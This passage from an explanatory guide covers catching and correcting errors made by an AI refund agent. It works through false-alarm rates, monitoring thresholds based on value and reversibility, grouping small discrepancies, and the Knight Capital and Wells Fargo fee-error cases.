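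The retailer would gain more from reducing false alarms than from improving the detection rate. Raising the detection rate to 99 percent would find about 7 more errors, but still only 31 percent of flags would be real errors. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would leave about 40 false flags, and 81 percent of flags would be real errors.

Matching payments by identifier should have a false alarm rate far below 1 percent, but a language model's rate may be higher than 1 percent. With the detection and false alarm rates of the judge model that Dubey tested, the retailer would receive about 99 true flags and 2,070 false ones.

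The proportion of flags that turn out to be errors also falls as the agent improves. If the retailer fixed the causes of most errors and only 18 remained, the original check would flag 17 of them and about 400 correct cases. Investigators would then find an error in about one flag in 25, and might reasonably doubt that the work was worthwhile. A check that suited the agent in its first month may therefore need stricter rules a year later.

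A second check can help investigators decide which flags to examine first. Suppose it is as accurate as the first check, uses different evidence, and makes mistakes unrelated to the first check's. If the retailer runs it on the 569 flagged cases, it will flag about 162 of the real errors again and only 4 of the correct cases. Investigators can start with these 166. They should not discard the other 403, because about 9 of them are real errors.

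Investigators sometimes dismiss real errors. If they dismiss 10 percent of them, 17 errors end up among the 415 flags closed as false alarms. To catch these, a second investigator can re-examine a random sample of closed flags without seeing the first investigator's conclusion. A sample of about 70 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 17, though the second investigator still has to recognise it as an error.

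### Thresholds by value and reversibility

Some errors are worth catching before the action takes effect. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent as it acts, flags anomalies, and either stops the agent or alerts a person. The report bases the need for monitoring on the stakes of the action, how easily someone could reverse it, and what the agent's design allows it to do (its affordances). For example, an agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions needs more monitoring than one that follows a fixed procedure.

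The paper, written by people from AI companies, universities and non-profit groups, also warns that agents already take considerable resources to run and that monitoring can require a comparable amount. Poorly configured monitoring may overwhelm the people who have to respond, or miss critical failures.

This is a reason to reserve real-time checks for actions that are both costly and hard to undo. Partnership on AI classifies financial transactions, deleted data and sent messages as irreversible. The retailer might hold refunds above 200 dollars until a check finishes, and check smaller ones the next day. If 3,000 of the 30,000 monthly refunds are above that amount, a check with a 1 percent false alarm rate would delay about 30 correct refunds a month, compared with about 300 if it were applied to every refund.

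The retailer can also investigate flags on the largest refunds first. If an investigation costs 10 dollars and 30 percent of flags are real errors, finding one real error costs about 33 dollars on average. For a refund smaller than that, an investigation costs more than the retailer can expect to recover or correct. This calculation treats each error as separate, but an error in a 20-dollar refund may be the first sign of a fault that affects thousands of others, so the retailer should still investigate a random share of the flags on small refunds.

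For refusals, the retailer should use the amount the customer requested, as it does in sampling, and set short deadlines. If a refusal was wrong, the retailer can pay later, but by then the customer may have thrown the item away or bought a replacement.

### Small breaks that share a cause

Many companies write off small differences because nobody has time to investigate them. Suppose the retailer automatically closes any break below 5 dollars. An update to the harness then makes the agent deduct a 3-dollar return fee, which the policy does not allow, from 2,000 refunds a month. Customers lose 6,000 dollars a month, yet the write-off rule closes every break.

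To avoid this, the retailer can group small breaks before closing them, for example by software version, carrier, refund reason or the exact amount of the difference. Suppose there are 40 breaks, and one software version handled a tenth of all refunds. If the breaks were unrelated to the software version, that version should account for about 4 of them. If it accounts for 38, the retailer should treat those 38 as one large error. The write-off limit should apply to the total for each group, not to each break.

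An organisation can also investigate a large error and still define its cause too narrowly. In October 2011, ten months before the router failure, one of Knight's trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to quote prices when the market opened on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added an item to a checklist. According to the SEC, Knight did not broadly consider whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from its other systems. A wider review might have exposed the missing controls on the router.

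### Wells Fargo's miscalculated fee

Wells Fargo used a software tool to help decide which borrowers facing foreclosure qualified for a loan modification, a change in terms that makes a mortgage easier to repay. The tool overstated attorneys' fees in its calculation. Borrowers never paid the overstated fees, but because of the error, some who should have qualified did not.

The CFPB found that the bank had learned of the problem in late 2013, reviewed it, and concluded that it did not prevent borrowers from getting modifications. The bank tried to correct the calculation but discovered in March 2018 that the error remained. Homeowners who later sued the bank similarly described a partial fix in 2015 and a related error that continued until 2018 (*Ryder v. Wells Fargo*, 2021).

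Wells Fargo disclosed the error in its report for the second quarter of 2018 and said an internal review had found it. The bank said the error had affected accounts in foreclosure between April 2010 and October 2015, when it corrected the error. A wider review then found related errors that had lasted until 30 April 2018, and the number of people affected rose.

| Date of the count | Affected | Completed foreclosures among them |
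|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2018 | about 625 customers | about 400 |
| Third quarter of 2018 | about 870 customers | about 545 |
| December 2022 | about 3,200 mortgage accounts | some, but no number given |

The last figure comes from the CFPB and counts accounts whose borrowers received an incorrect decision about help with their mortgage, so it may use a broader definition than the first two. Wells Fargo initially set aside $8 million for the affected customers, but by 2022 it was paying about $77.2 million.

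Counting only completed foreclosures would have missed much of the harm. The plaintiffs in *Ryder v. Wells Fargo* represented about 1,830 homeowners whose homes the bank had not sold in foreclosure. Some affected borrowers had sold their homes in short sales, for less than they owed on their mortgages.

The size of an incorrect number can be a poor measure of the harm it causes. A fee that is slightly too high makes no difference to most applications, but it reverses the decision for a borrower close to the limit. Rerunning past refusals with the correct figure shows how many decisions change. This would have been fairly straightforward for the tool, which was conventional software with fixed formulas. An AI agent may answer differently each time, so the retailer would need a program to apply the rule, or people to decide the cases again.

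### Searching past actions for the same cause

The retailer's random sample of 600 was drawn from 10,000 refusals, so if a reviewer finds one wrongful refusal in it, that suggests about 17 overall. Paying only the customer in the sample would leave the others without their money.

Suppose the customer asked for a refund on 10 June for a parcel that arrived on 5 June. The carrier writes the day first, as 05/06, but the agent read this as 6 May. It calculated that 35 days had passed and refused the request under the retailer's 30-day limit. The investigator now knows the cause and can search for it directly.

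The search should cover every request in the returns system with a delivery date in this format, not just the refusals the reviewers saw. A misreading is possible only when the day is 12 or lower and differs from the month, which narrows the list. A program can then recalculate the number of days from the carrier's records and compare the result with the agent's decision.

The same cause can produce errors in the customer's favour. For a parcel that arrived on 6 May, the carrier would have written 06/05, which the agent may have read as 5 June. If the customer requested a refund on 20 June, the agent would then have counted 15 days since delivery instead of 45 and granted a refund that the policy excluded. In the review of investment accounts, Wells Fargo likewise found that it had charged some customers too much in fees and others too little. An investigator who searches only for complaints,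 or only for refusals, will miss the errors that favoured customers.

The search should go back to the first day the cause could have operated. If the audit trail shows that the fault appeared with a new harness version on 3 February, the investigator starts there, then samples January decisions to check whether the fault is older. The investigator should also test the end date, since the repair may not have worked. The retailer can run copies of the cases with confirmed errors through the corrected agent several times, and check a fresh sample of live decisions a week later.

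Sometimes the records do not show which past actions were wrong, or sorting them would cost more than paying everyone. Wells Fargo faced this problem with the fees it charged mortgage applicants to extend a promised interest rate. An internal review found that some borrowers had paid for delays that were mainly the bank's fault. Wells Fargo believed that a substantial number of the fees were correct, but by the end of July 2018 it had refunded nearly everyone who had paid one, at a total of more than $100 million including interest. The retailer could likewise pay small refunds without checking each case, and investigate individually only when a wrong payment would be expensive or the customer disputes the result.
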